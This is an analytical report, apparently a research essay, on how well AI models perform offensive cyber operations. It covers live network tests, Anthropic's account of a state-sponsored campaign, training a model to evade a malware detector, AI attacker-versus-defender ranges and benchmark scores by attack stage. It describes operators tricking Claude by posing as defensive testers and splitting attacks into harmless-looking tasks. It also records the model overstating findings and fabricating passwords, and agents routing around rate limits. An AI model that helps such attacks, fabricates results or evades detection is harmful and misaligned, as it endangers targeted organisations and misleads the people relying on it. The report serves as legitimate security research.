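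A live network can also be easier than a range. All ten professionals found at least one critical vulnerability at the university, and several of the critical flaws that ARTEMIS found were default passwords or services that required no password. A network with thousands of machines usually has some that nobody has maintained properly, whereas Zero Energy's designers had spent months removing weaknesses like these. So it was fairly easy to get in somewhere at the university, though nobody who tried found most of the ways in.

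### Later live tests

Companies have since reported larger tests, but with less evidence. In August 2026, Armadin (2026) described a three-day attack on an unnamed institution, in which 26,000 AI agents carried out 17 million actions. The company reports 238 security findings and 38 "validated attack paths". A second company, TENEX.ai, defended the network and sorted through 101,169 alerts, which suggests how much noise a thorough search can make. Both companies sell the systems they were demonstrating, and the figures come from their own press release. Even if all 238 findings were real, they could be most of the network's weaknesses or a small fraction, because nobody knows the total.

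XBOW, another company that sells automated testing, says its agent reached first place on HackerOne, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*. HackerOne is a platform where organisations reward people who report flaws in their systems. The organisation that receives a report can check it, but an attacker has no one to check its findings.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

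In November 2025, Anthropic described an espionage campaign that used its Claude models to target about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

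The operators persuaded Claude to take part by claiming to work for security firms running defensive tests. Their software split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. People made the decisions between stages, and Anthropic estimates that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

| Stage | What the model did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Which organisations to attack |
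| Reconnaissance | Mapped networks and services | Whether to move on to an attack |
| Exploitation | Found flaws, then wrote and tested exploits | Whether to use the exploits |
| Lateral movement | Collected passwords and tried them on other systems | Whether to use them on sensitive systems |
| Data theft | Searched the data and sorted it by value | What to take and keep |

In one of Anthropic's examples, the model spent one to four hours on an attack, from the first scan to exploring the network behind the breached system, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the exploit. In another, the model worked on a database for two to six hours, and the operator needed five to twenty minutes to decide which data to take.

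This division of labour roughly matches which tasks could be checked automatically. The model could confirm that an exploit worked, because a successful one made the target contact a server the attackers controlled. No automatic test could determine which company was worth attacking, whether the next step was worth the risk, or which stolen files mattered. The operators may have kept those decisions for other reasons, such as orders from their superiors, so the pattern is only weak evidence that they kept them because checks were missing.

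### Why false claims survived

Anthropic reports that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data" during the campaign. Some passwords it claimed to have didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to validate its results carefully, and Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic doesn't explain why the false passwords weren't caught right away, even though trying a password takes seconds. In a live network, there are several likely reasons. Failed logins are risky, so an attacker has reason to test sparingly. Hours or days can pass between when the model reports a password and when somebody uses it. If the password then fails, its owner may have changed it, or it may never have worked. The model also wrote the records that its operators used to continue the attack, so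 a false entry could pass from one session to the next.

On a cyber range, the evaluator already has the correct password or flag and can compare it with the agent's claim at once, without alerting anyone. If the result is unclear, the evaluator can reset the range and repeat the step. An intruder in a real network has no known answer to compare against and cannot reset the network.

Publicly available information presented as a discovery is harder to catch. The information was real, so no login or comparison would have exposed the mistake, and only someone who knew the information was already public could have caught it.

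Scores from ranges can expose this weakness, but they can also hide it. An agent that submits an invented flag gets zero, and so does an agent that admits it has failed, although the invented result would be much worse for someone running a real attack. Markovic writes that the reviewers of the 111 studies found agents accepting plausible output as proof that an action had worked. The reviewers advise against letting one model both carry out an action and decide whether it succeeded.

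Validation also limits how much an attacker gains from automation. If people still do 10% to 20% of the work, automating the rest lets them handle at most five to ten times as many attacks, however fast the model is. Every false claim they have to investigate reduces that number further.

### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Outsiders can't verify most of the report, including its description of the attackers and the model's role. It names no victims and includes none of the network addresses, file fingerprints or logs that security companies often publish so that others can look for the same intruder. Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold these details to protect the victims and its investigation.

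The figure of 80% to 90% is also hard to interpret. Anthropic says it examined the pace and volume of requests and patterns of activity, but it doesn't define a unit of work. Thousands of routine scans could make up most of the activity while a few human decisions determined the result. In the two examples that include times, people contributed only about 3% to 5% of the hours, so the estimate must measure something other than time.

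Anthropic has an interest in presenting its model as powerful, and its report argues that defenders need Claude too. The company's admission that the model made things up is more credible because it makes the product look worse. But the report gives no count of false claims, so we can't compare the model's reliability with that of ARTEMIS.

Other analysts read the campaign more cautiously. Irregular describes Claude as a tool that made a skilled team more effective, while people remained responsible for targeting, verification and key decisions. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the think tank CSIS, calls autonomous attacks "largely aspirational" and treats GTG-1002 as one of the first confirmed cases, not as the norm. CSIS considers a breach of nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 more representative. In that breach, one capable operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT to work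 faster and on a larger scale, but personally directed every stage.

"Aspirational" is too strong a word after July 2026, when OpenAI agents under test broke into the live systems of Hugging Face.

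## Staying undetected: malware detectors and defended test networks

An intruder can see whether a stolen password works, but usually can't see whether anyone has noticed the login, because that evidence is in the defender's logs and alerts. If nothing happens after the login, the intruder can't tell whether the security software raised an alert. Even if it did, the staff may not have read it yet, or they may be watching to find every machine the intruder controls before they throw him out.

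Waiting also doesn't settle whether an intrusion has gone undetected, because an investigator may find traces of it in the organisation's logs weeks later. By then the attack may be over, so the answer comes too late to guide it.

Unread alerts are a realistic possibility. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) cites a four-year study of security operations centres, the teams that monitor organisations' networks. Analysts faced between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which 0.01%, or about two to thirteen a day, came from real attacks. That percentage is one-tenth of the one in Epp's imagined network.

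An analyst can also see the evidence and dismiss it. The Indian Express' *Why AI still struggles to defend against cyberattacks* reports on a test by the security company Simbian, in which 11 AI models searched between 75,000 and 135,000 log entries for signs of an attack. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, saw an average of 159 malicious entries but reported only 113, and it found 4% to 5% of all the malicious entries. That low rate offers an intruder little safety, because a single reported entry may be enough to start an investigation, and the model found signs of roughly half the stages of the attacks.

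The intruder gets a clear signal only when the defenders react, for example by locking an account or cutting a machine off from the network. Such a reaction can reveal that the intruder has been detected, but it tends to come too late to save the operation. Without a reaction, the intruder still can't be sure of having stayed hidden.

### What each retry costs

In the example of ten steps in a row, an attacker with a 70% chance per try and up to three tries per step completed the attack 76% of the time. Suppose that every try, whether it works or not, now also carries a 5% chance of detection, and that detection ends the operation. A try then succeeds unnoticed 66.5% of the time (0.7 × 0.95). It fails unnoticed 28.5% of the time (0.3 × 0.95), and only then can the attacker try again. The chance of completing one step within three tries is

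0.665 × (1 + 0.285 + 0.285²) ≈ 0.909

and the chance of completing all ten is about 38%. The small risks add up because a successful attack takes 13 or 14 tries on average, and the chance of making that many tries unnoticed is only about half.

Checking each step still helps the attacker, but less than it does without detection. An attacker who faces the same 5% risk of detection per try but can't retry completes the attack only 1.7% of the time. The option to retry adds about 37 percentage points to the success rate, compared with 73 without detection. Even unlimited retries succeed only 48% of the time, whereas without detection they would eventually complete every attack.

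The calculation assumes that the risk stays the same however often the attacker tries. Prinos and Brush found that the risk can rise. They work for Horizon3.ai, which sells an automated attack tool called NodeZero, and they ran it repeatedly against a small network that Microsoft's Defender XDR was protecting. Defender XDR collects signs of suspicious behaviour from all the machines and can respond automatically. In early trials, alerts left over from one attack raised Microsoft's risk rating for the machines. Defender XDR then locked accounts, isolated machines and stopped NodeZero's later attacks, and several runs in a row produced almost no results. The researchers had to clear the old alerts between runs to get a fair test.

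An intruder in a real network normally gets no such reset. If the detection risk in the ten-step example doubles each time the attacker repeats a step, from 5% to 10% and then 20%, the chance of completing the attack falls from 38% to 30%.

### A malware detector as a success check

One part of evasion, getting past a malware detector, has a usable check. The detector classifies a program as harmful or not, and someone who has the detector can run it repeatedly without touching anyone's network.

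Kyle Avery of the security company Outflank used this in a 2025 experiment. He trained a small model with verifiable rewards, using the verdict of Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, a widely used commercial product, as the automatic check on each attempt. Outflank's *Training Specialist Models*, the announcement of his conference talk, points out that the large AI laboratories train models this way in broad fields such as mathematics and programming but neglect niches such as evading detectors, which leaves room for small teams.

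Mott reports in *AI malware can now evade Microsoft Defender* that the trained model produced malware that completely bypassed the detector about 8% of the time. Avery said Anthropic's AI did so less than 1% of the time and DeepSeek's less than 0.5%.

Avery gave these figures to the news site Dark Reading, and Mott's article doesn't state the number of attempts or which versions of the other models Avery tested. Avery's model had also practised this task, and the others presumably had not, so comparing the small model before and after its training would show more directly what the reward contributed. Still, as Wei's rule predicts, a small model overtook much larger ones on a narrow task that could be checked automatically.

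Mott considers an 8% evasion rate too low to be of much use to unskilled attackers. That is true for someone who uses the model's output untested, since the detector would catch 92% of it. The low rate matters less to an attacker who can test on a copy of the detector first, because failures there only use up computing time.

### A copy of the detector isn't a copy of the defender

A test result from a private copy applies to one product with one set of settings. Six leading vendors, including Microsoft, together hold 57.7% of the market for protecting companies' machines, according to figures that Prinos and Brush cite. Microsoft's product has more than 100 basic settings. Even if each could only be on or off, 100 settings would allow about 10^30 combinations (2^100). Microsoft also advises companies to adjust the settings to their own software. A copy with the standard settings may therefore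 allow a program that the target's copy would block.

By default, the part of the product that locks accounts and isolates machines works automatically. Customers can limit how much it does on its own and exempt particular accounts, but Microsoft doesn't reveal how it reaches each decision. Prinos and Brush report that its behaviour varied during their tests, so a result from the copy can go out of date even if the customer changes nothing.

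A larger difficulty is that a security team can notice things that the product misses. One study that Prinos and Brush cite tested eleven commercial products against four simulated campaigns and found that most of them neither blocked nor recorded the majority of the attacks. Another found that such products tend to split a long attack into separate alerts, each too weak to justify a response, so a person or another system has to connect them. An attacker who has tested on a copy of the product may therefore be right that it will raise no alert but wrong that nobody will notice. For example, an analyst can phone an employee to ask whether she logged in at three in the morning, and the attacker can't predict her answer by testing on the copy.

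### AI attackers against AI defenders

Evaluators can get closer to real conditions by adding an active defender to a cyber range. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI attacker on simulated networks with and without AI defenders. The attacker's success rate was between 41% and 100% without defenders and between 0% and 55% with them. On a simulated company network, the defender slowed the attacker by a factor of three and reduced the number of machines it took over by 45%. On a simulated military network, the attacker took over all 16 machines without a defender and none with one.

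These numbers count captured flags or machines, so they don't measure stealth. Much of a defender's work is closing security gaps. If the defender changes a password before the attack, an intruder relying on it fails whether or not anyone notices.

A follow-up study, *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), also recorded when the defender noticed the attack. The study included 20 experiments on the same two kinds of network, a company's with about 20 machines and a military one with about 15. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to imitate one of five known hacking groups. The defender was either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, a much smaller model that Alias Robotics developed for defenders who don't want to send data to an outside provider. The defender had 30 minutes to prepare, and the attacker then had about five and a half hours.

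| Network | Defender | Machines lost per experiment | First detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Opus 4.6 | 2 to 8 | After 21 minutes to 2 hours; once never |
| Company | alias2-mini | 6 to 12 | After 8 minutes to 2 hours; twice never |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 0 | After 10 to 90 minutes |
| Military | alias2-mini | 0 to 2 | Once after 16 minutes; once never; no measurement in three |

Balassone and colleagues count all ten experiments on the company network as compromises and all ten on the military network as successful defences or stalemates. Two of these cases are less clear. Under the study's rule, a compromise requires control of the whole domain (the system that manages the network's accounts) or of at least three machines. One attacker on the company network took only the two firewalls, yet the researchers counted this as a compromise. An attacker on the military network also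 took two machines, after the defender's session had ended, and they counted that as a defence. Without these two cases, the results on the two networks are still very different.

The defenders may not explain the difference. In earlier tests without a defender, an AI attacker needed about four hours to take over the company network and about 48 hours for the military one, so an attacker with five and a half hours would probably have failed to take over the military network even if it were undefended. Balassone and colleagues reply that the attackers had run out of promising routes well before the end, and they attribute the difference to the layout of the networks. The military network strictly separates its parts, while the company network let an intruder move around easily and still had factory-set passwords on some equipment.

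### Noticed early, noticed late, never noticed

The study measures detection time from the attacker's first observable action to the defender's first alert, log entry or response. The median was about half an hour in the 13 experiments with a recorded time. According to the study's text, the defender never noticed the attacker in three experiments, but its table lists four.

The time of detection had little to do with the outcome. The defender that detected its attacker fastest, after eight minutes, still lost every machine, including its own. In another experiment, the defender never noticed an attacker who took over the whole domain in 84 minutes. On the military network, the defender lost almost nothing whether it detected the attacker early or late. The 5% rule in the ten-step example therefore underestimates an attacker's chances against a weak defender, because detection ends an operation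 only if the defender can respond effectively.

Going unnoticed wasn't good evidence of stealth either. One of the four unnoticed attackers made more than 80,000 attempts to guess passwords on the military network, and its opponent, alias2-mini, missed them. An attacker who took the lack of detection as a sign of skill would have been mistaken, and so would a developer who rewarded the model for it.

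None of the attackers used the usual methods of hiding, such as disguising their traffic or deleting traces, although several of the groups they imitated are known for them. But in eight of the ten experiments on the company network, the attacker took over the defender's tool for managing machines, which still had its default password. The attacker's commands then looked like ordinary administration. Balassone and colleagues found that changing default passwords in advance helped the defenders more than any other measure they took.

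One of these attackers also searched more than 48,000 alerts in the defender's monitoring system. It was looking for user names, but an intruder with that access could also see some of what the security software had detected. This is the closest these experiments come to letting an attacker check whether it is undetected. The check is incomplete, because an alert doesn't show whether a person has read it or what they plan to do.

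Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which developed both alias2-mini and the software that ran the agents, and one works for CYBER RANGES, which supplied the networks. The study declares no competing interests. Yet Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* uses the earlier study to promote alias2-mini to defence ministries and operators of critical infrastructure. The follow-up's results are less favourable to alias2-mini, which lost an average of 9.8 machines on the company network, compared with 4.6 for Opus 4.6. A language model drafted the account of each experiment from the logs, though a person checked each account against the logs.

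### A benchmark that marks down noise

Neither of these studies deducts points when an attacker sets off an alert, and the ranges AISI used in April didn't either. *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) does penalise conspicuous behaviour. Its 14 small tasks are modelled on mistakes that AI agents made while looking for flaws in real web services. Each task has a discreet solution and a reckless one, and both lead to the flag.

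Three AI models judge stealth by reading the complete record of each attempt, and no detector or defender takes part. An attempt fails the stealth test if at least two of the models object to it. They look for six kinds of mistake, including setting off a site's defences, sending needless requests, leaking a password the agent has found and deleting real data. Deleting data is harmful, but defenders might not notice it, so the score is closer to a measure of professional discipline than of the chance of getting caught.

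Across 771 attempts by eight models, the agents solved the task 68.4% of the time but did so cleanly only 43.8% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest clean success rate, at 53.8%, and solved the task recklessly in another 27.4% of its attempts. Arcee's Trinity Large Thinking was reckless in only 6.1% of its attempts, partly because it solved far fewer tasks. Its clean success rate was 34.8%.

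Each pair of judges agreed on 90% to 94% of the verdicts. This suggests that they apply similar standards, but those standards may not match what a real security team would notice, and Dawson and Wood have not yet compared the verdicts with those of human experts. All three judges are also among the eight models being tested. On one task, agents found the flag in 70.4% of the attempts but the judges accepted none as clean, which could mean that every agent was careless or that the rule was too strict.

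Dawson and Wood didn't ask the agents to be discreet, so the results show how the models behave by default, not how well they could hide if they tried. Some records suggest that the models also overlook the few warnings an attacker can see. When a service refused requests because too many had arrived too quickly, models treated the refusal as an obstacle to get around. Dawson and Wood chose these records because they were revealing, so the sample can't show how often this happens. The test software may have contributed, because it cut off any command after 30 seconds while some services required a 60-second wait.

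A better test would combine capable models, realistic security software and defenders who respond. AISI announced in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy was a partial step. Help Net Security notes that its machines had automatic protection but that it had no security team.

Such a range could also help train an attacking model. A developer who runs both sides can see when the defender first raises an alert and lower the attacker's reward accordingly, giving the model feedback that a real intruder lacks. Balassone and colleagues suggest going further and letting AI attackers and defenders improve by playing against each other, though they haven't tried it. A model trained this way would learn to avoid the defenders it had practised against. We don't know how well that would carry over to a human team with different software and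 habits, and an attacker couldn't safely test it.

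## AI scores by attack stage in 2025 and 2026

Scores from different benchmarks are a poor basis for comparing attack stages. Agents had 20 minutes in AnonVul and two hours in ExploitGym, so a lower score on logic flaws may partly reflect the shorter time limit. A fairer comparison needs one evaluator to test the same models in the same way on several stages. Irregular has done this with a series of OpenAI's models, including GPT-5 in August 2025. A Google study from a few months earlier provides a baseline.

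### Google DeepMind's 50 challenges

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished capture-the-flag challenges. They wanted to cover the parts of an attack that normally require the most time, money or skill. The model could send up to 30 commands per challenge, and it solved 11 of the 50.

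| Skill | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Operational security (avoiding discovery and identification) | 40% |
| Developing malware | 30% |
| Reconnaissance | 11% |
| Exploiting vulnerabilities | 6% |

The model did best at staying hidden, where a real attacker has almost no check, and worst at exploiting vulnerabilities, where the check is very good. This is the opposite of the order we would expect if good checks determined how well models perform. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the hiding challenges needed fewer long sequences of exactly correct commands. On the exploitation challenges, the model often fell back on generic strategies.

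If each challenge belonged to only one group, the percentages correspond to 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16. With groups this small, one more exploit would have doubled the lowest score, but the gap between the top and bottom groups is still unlikely to be due to chance alone.

The prediction from Wei's rule and Heelan's conditions is about improvement, though, and the stage with the lowest initial score can still improve the fastest. The 2025 scores are therefore more useful as a baseline than as a test of that prediction. They are also connected to the later results because the challenges came from Pattern Labs, now called Irregular.

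### Irregular's scores from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra

Irregular sorts its small challenges into three groups. Network attack simulation covers mapping a network and getting past or into components such as firewalls and file servers. Vulnerability research and exploitation covers working out what a compiled program does, finding its flaws, breaking weak cryptography and writing exploits. Evasion covers avoiding security and monitoring tools. The model attempts each challenge several times, and Irregular reports the average success rate for each group.

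OpenAI describes one of the network challenges in its system card for GPT-5 (the safety document it publishes with a model). GPT-5's direct attack on the computer that held the flag failed. The model then found log files on an open file server, used them to work out how the computer communicated with other machines, and got the flag by impersonating one of those machines.

| Model | Network attack simulation | Vulnerabilities and exploits | Evasion |
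|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 49% | 35% | 51% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex (December 2025) | 79% | 80% | 49% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 86% | 72% | 53% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 88% | 73% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 92% | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, first report | 98% | 91% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, second report | 94% | 85% | 51% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 100% | 100% | 52% |

GPT-5 did slightly better at evasion than at anything else. Thirteen months later, Astra succeeded in every attempt in the other two groups, while the evasion score had barely changed. The early and late rows measure different things, which weakens the apparent match with the prediction.

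GPT-5 had 50 turns for each of 36 challenges. It solved 17 of the 18 easy ones, 8 of the 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. OpenAI says that by GPT-5.4, Irregular was using only medium and hard challenges and allowing up to 1,000 turns. If Irregular also dropped the easy evasion challenges, later models still scored about 50% on a harder set, which would mean that they improved. The extra turns could explain some of that improvement, and some of the much larger gains in the other two groups.

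The two Codex rows are also hard to compare with the others. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex and its *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3-Codex both omit the number of challenges. According to the second evaluation, GPT-5.3-Codex ran in OpenAI's own software with web search, while the models Irregular compared it with ran in Irregular's software.

The comparison becomes fairer from GPT-5.4 onwards, because the number of medium and hard challenges stays at 22. Over that period the vulnerability score rose by 27 points, the network score by 12 and the evasion score by 4.

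A four-point gain is too small to count as progress, because scores for the same model differ by at least that much between reports. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives Sol scores that are four to six points higher than those in the later report on Astra. The evasion score rose by one point from Sol to Astra based on Sol's later score, but fell by four based on its earlier one.

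The evasion average may also hide larger changes on individual challenges. Irregular reports that GPT-5.5 and Sol each solved all 22 challenges at least once, while Astra solved 20. Astra always succeeded in the other two groups, so the two it never solved must be evasion challenges. If Irregular divides the 22 about equally among the three groups, there are about seven evasion challenges, and each accounts for about 14 points of the average. Astra may have become reliable at some of them while failing others that older models occasionally solved.

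### Real products and long scenarios

The vulnerability group can't measure further gains once a model scores 100%, but Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark is a harder test of similar skills. It uses current commercial and open-source products with their normal defences and no planted flaws. Each challenge sets an objective that a machine can verify, and the model has to work out how to reach it.

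Sol solved 34 of the 226 challenges (15%) and Astra solved 86 (38%). On the small vulnerability challenges, Astra led Sol by only 15 points because Sol's score left no room for a larger lead. The FrontierCyber results show that the improvement was substantial, though neither model solved any challenges in Irregular's top "Elite" category.

Irregular estimates the difficulty of each challenge in advance, but its estimates don't match what models find difficult.

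| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did slightly better on the "hard" challenges than on the "easy" ones, and Astra did better on "hard" than on "medium". If specialists can't predict which challenges in one benchmark will be harder for a model, we shouldn't assume when comparing stages that a medium evasion challenge is as hard as a medium exploitation challenge.

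FrontierCyber includes both memory bugs and authorization flaws. For example, Sol found a way for an app on several current phones to read, change or delete other apps' files. Separate scores for the two would be a good test of whether the model does worse on authorization flaws when it has a clear objective, but Irregular's published results group the challenges only by difficulty.

Verifying that a model reached an objective also reveals little about how it did so. In one challenge, Sol had to run code outside a sandbox. It searched the software's public source code and found a fix that developers had added 55 minutes before the test began. The installed version still had the flaw, and Sol exploited it within five hours of the fix. The developers released a version with the fix four days later. Because the fix led Sol to the flaw, as it could have led an attacker, this success required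 less original searching than most of the others.

Irregular tests models on whole operations using longer scenarios based on real incidents. Its *CyScenarioBench* describes simulated networks with monitoring tools that respond to the attacker and simulated employees who answer messages. In some scenarios, the model has to extract a password from a recorded meeting. Neither GPT-5.2-Codex nor GPT-5.3-Codex completed a scenario. The average success rate was then 11% for GPT-5.4, 26% for GPT-5.5, 27% for Sol and 59% for Astra.

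This rise, from 0% in February 2026 to 59% in September, doesn't fit the prediction well. A long scenario has a clear final check but leaves the model to judge many intermediate steps by itself, as Zero Energy did, yet progress was fast. Oddly, models also became much better in networks with active monitoring while their evasion scores stayed flat. An alert doesn't necessarily end an attempt, so they may have completed more scenarios without becoming stealthier.

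### Booz Allen's index

Models can also score poorly on a stage that has a good check. In *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), Booz Allen, an American consultancy that works for the military and other government agencies, ranks 18 American and Chinese models by their ability to attack. Half of a model's score depends on how far it gets through a defended test network, as recorded in the network's logs. The other half depends on finding vulnerabilities in compiled software without the source code.

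The vulnerability test used two programs. One was small and contained a planted flaw, and Booz Allen writes that models of every kind scored near the maximum on it. The other was a large software library with a real flaw that the models had not seen before. Booz Allen reports that all nine leading models it tested scored zero on the library. One model analysed the vulnerable component correctly but then dismissed it as safe.

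A machine can verify an exploit for either flaw by running it, so a final check can't explain the difference. The library's flaw was much harder to find because there was far more machine code to read and the mistake was subtler. A check helps only after the model has suspected a flaw and tried to trigger it.

OpenAI describes a related problem in its system card for GPT-5.5. The model ran for days at a time on browsers and other well-protected software and found credible memory bugs, but it never turned one into a complete exploit. OpenAI says the model searched widely enough but was poor at choosing which leads to pursue and at turning crashes into control of the program. A crash accurately signals a fault but doesn't show whether it will lead to an exploit.

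Booz Allen's result is weak evidence. Right after reporting the nine zeros, the firm writes that Anthropic's leading models did identify the flaw and that Claude Mythos 5 understood it well enough to exploit it. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* points out this contradiction and suggests that the zeros apply to the scoring and not to every attempt. The ranking also gives eight of the 18 models a vulnerability score of zero, even though models of every kind supposedly did well on the planted flaw.

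The models also had a weaker check than in CyberGym, because they couldn't rebuild the library with a sanitizer without the source code. The index tested each model at one point in time, so it can show that a checkable task is still hard, but not how quickly models are improving at it.

No model in the index scored higher for finding vulnerabilities than for getting through the network. This also contradicts the expected order, but it may only reflect the scoring method, because the network score gives points for each stage a model reaches, starting with reconnaissance.

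Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th in Booz Allen's index with 13 points, compared with 80 for the leader, listed as Claude Mythos. When Booz Allen added better software that supplied tools, memory and feedback, Sonnet 5 performed about as well as Mythos. Feedback may have been important, but Booz Allen added everything at once, so its contribution is unknown. The firm published the index together with a product for disrupting AI attackers, so it benefits if readers conclude that the threat is severe.

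### What attackers use Claude for

Tests measure what models can do when asked to attack, but Anthropic has also published data on what attackers actually ask for. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It sorted 13,873 observed actions by the tactics in MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue.

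Evasion was the most common tactic, and 84.4% of the accounts used Claude for it. Two-thirds used Claude to develop malware. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which made up 0.7% of all observed actions.

Between the first and second halves of the year, use of Claude to identify accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and use for automated data theft rose by 6.2%. Its use for phishing, a way to gain access, fell by 8.6%. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) describes this as a shift from gaining access towards work inside the network. Guru and colleagues also rated each account's risk, and the share rated medium or higher rose from 33% to 56%. They link the increase to activities such as lateral movement and stealing stored passwords, but say better detection by Anthropic may also have contributed.

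These figures are not evidence that models became better at lateral movement, because an account that asked Claude for help with it counts the same whether or not the intruder reached a second machine. Guru and colleagues state that their risk ratings don't predict whether an attack will succeed. The difference between use and success is clearest for evasion. Attackers asked for help with it more than with anything else, but Irregular found that models succeeded at it only about half the time.

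The sample also leaves out attackers Anthropic didn't catch or had too little detail about, so it probably underrepresents those who are good at hiding.

Most of the accounts used Claude to prepare code, which an attacker can test on a private machine, and few used it to make decisions inside a compromised network. This pattern does fit Heelan's distinction between offline and live work. But many attackers may never have broken into a network, and others may not have wanted to trust an AI model with access they had worked to get.

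### Stages that nobody scores

Published scores don't show how fast models are improving at stages that no benchmark measures. Booz Allen's index follows an attack through seven stages, from reconnaissance to control of the network, but gives no points for staying unnoticed. Its reconnaissance score can show that a model scanned the network, but not that the model found everything important. Neither the index nor Irregular's three groups measure how well a model chooses which organisation to attack.

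Rodriguez and colleagues had already criticized evaluations in 2025 for focusing on exploitation and neglecting evasion and persistence (keeping access after the first break-in). They considered the two neglected areas promising for AI, which was reasonable because their model had done best at staying hidden.

This bias makes the prediction hard to refute. The clearest evidence against it would be rapid progress at a stage without checks. But measuring that progress requires a check, which a developer could also use for training, as with simulated networks. So the rapid improvement on long scenarios could mean that models don't need good checks, or that developers have been training them on similar scenarios with good checks.

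### Evasion scores and the attacker's missing check

Evasion scores also depend on what the evaluator counts as detection and what it builds to register it. Astra's 52% is its success rate against the tools Irregular chose. A real intruder faces different tools and can't see their alerts.

Some tests give the model information that an intruder would lack. In one scenario on OpenAI's cyber range, the model has to evade security software and can reach a machine that reveals the network's detection rules. If the model triggers too many defences at once, it loses access for a while, so it can tell that something went wrong. GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 failed this scenario, while GPT-5.5 passed.

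This may show what models can do when they get usable feedback on evasion, but a pass requires only one success in 16 attempts. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail all 16 attempts in 44% of tests. GPT-5.4 may therefore have been about as good as GPT-5.5 but less lucky.

### How much the flat line shows

Irregular may have written harder challenges for evasion, so the gap between 52% and 100% doesn't prove that evasion is a harder skill. Changes in scores over time are more informative than scores at a single point.

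Suppose a new model multiplies the odds of success on every challenge by five, and the challenges within each group are equally hard. A group at 51% would rise to 84%, one at 85% to 97%, and one at 94% to 99%. Scores near the middle would rise the most. If Astra had improved on Sol equally in all three groups, evasion should have shown the largest gain. It showed almost none, so the ceiling at 100% can't explain why evasion gained less than the other groups. If anything, the ceiling reduces Astra's measured lead in the other two groups, as the FrontierCyber results suggest.

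The argument is weaker if the evasion challenges differ greatly in difficulty. If half were trivial and half almost impossible, the average score would stay near 50% even as models improved considerably. GPT-5.5 and Sol each solved all 22 of Irregular's challenges at least once, so none is impossible, but a few could still be hard enough to hold the average down.

### Training data, task length and speed

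If progress on evasion really is slower, possible causes include a shortage of material for models to learn from, as well as the missing check. Researchers publish many detailed accounts of vulnerabilities and solved hacking exercises, but intruders who stay hidden rarely publish how they did it.

Task length could explain why exploitation overtook evasion. In the DeepMind study, evasion was easier partly because it needed fewer long, precise sequences of commands. Models have since become much better at long tasks, and evaluators have raised their limits from 30 commands to as many as 1,000 turns. Both changes would help most with the long exploitation challenges, even if automatic success checks made no difference.

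Irregular gives a similar explanation for an earlier jump on its hardest challenges, which demand expert-level vulnerability research. The best models solved almost none of these until the middle of 2025, but about 60% by late autumn. Irregular credits better reasoning, better-chosen training data and better software around the models. Automatic checks can contribute to the first two, because developers can use checkable tasks to improve a model's reasoning and to choose training examples.

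Speed may also matter. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.4-Thinking Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model did worse when it had to decide quickly, which the company says makes its skills less useful where an attacker must avoid detection. A vulnerable program doesn't change while the model works, but a defender who has just seen an alert may act within minutes.

After training on a malware detector's verdicts, Avery's small model evaded the detector more often than much larger models did. This is some evidence that checks matter in their own right. A direct test would train two copies of the same model on the same evasion tasks for the same time, but base only one copy's reward on whether a detector noticed it.
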